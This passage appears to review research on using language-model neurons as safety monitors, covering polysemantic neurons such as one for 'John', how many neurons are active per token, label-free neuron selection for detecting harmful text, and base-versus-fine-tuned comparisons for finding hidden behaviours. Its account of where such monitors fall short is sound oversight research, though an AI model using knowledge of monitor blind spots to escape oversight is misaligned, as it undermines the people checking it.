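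In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's computation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This may not be enough for a monitor. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the Gospel writer John. The neuron's contribution is easy to understand, but a monitor couldn't tell from its activation alone whether someone was asking about hacking or scripture.

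The number of active neurons is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of its normal value. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. SAEs with 64 active latents at each of 60 layers would give 3,840 in total, though they might not preserve the model's predictions as well. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate by labelling neurons.

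Cammarata's audits and Shone and Dunlap's first study concern what neurons mean, not how well they work as monitors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as monitors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons for detecting harmful text without labelled training examples, using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most, and its effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

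Neurons are therefore a plausible option when people can describe a harm but have no examples of it. To detect novelty, however, nobody can choose the relevant neurons in advance. The monitor would have to learn which neurons stay inactive on trusted inputs, and because hundreds of thousands are active at each token, almost any new input might activate an unusual combination.
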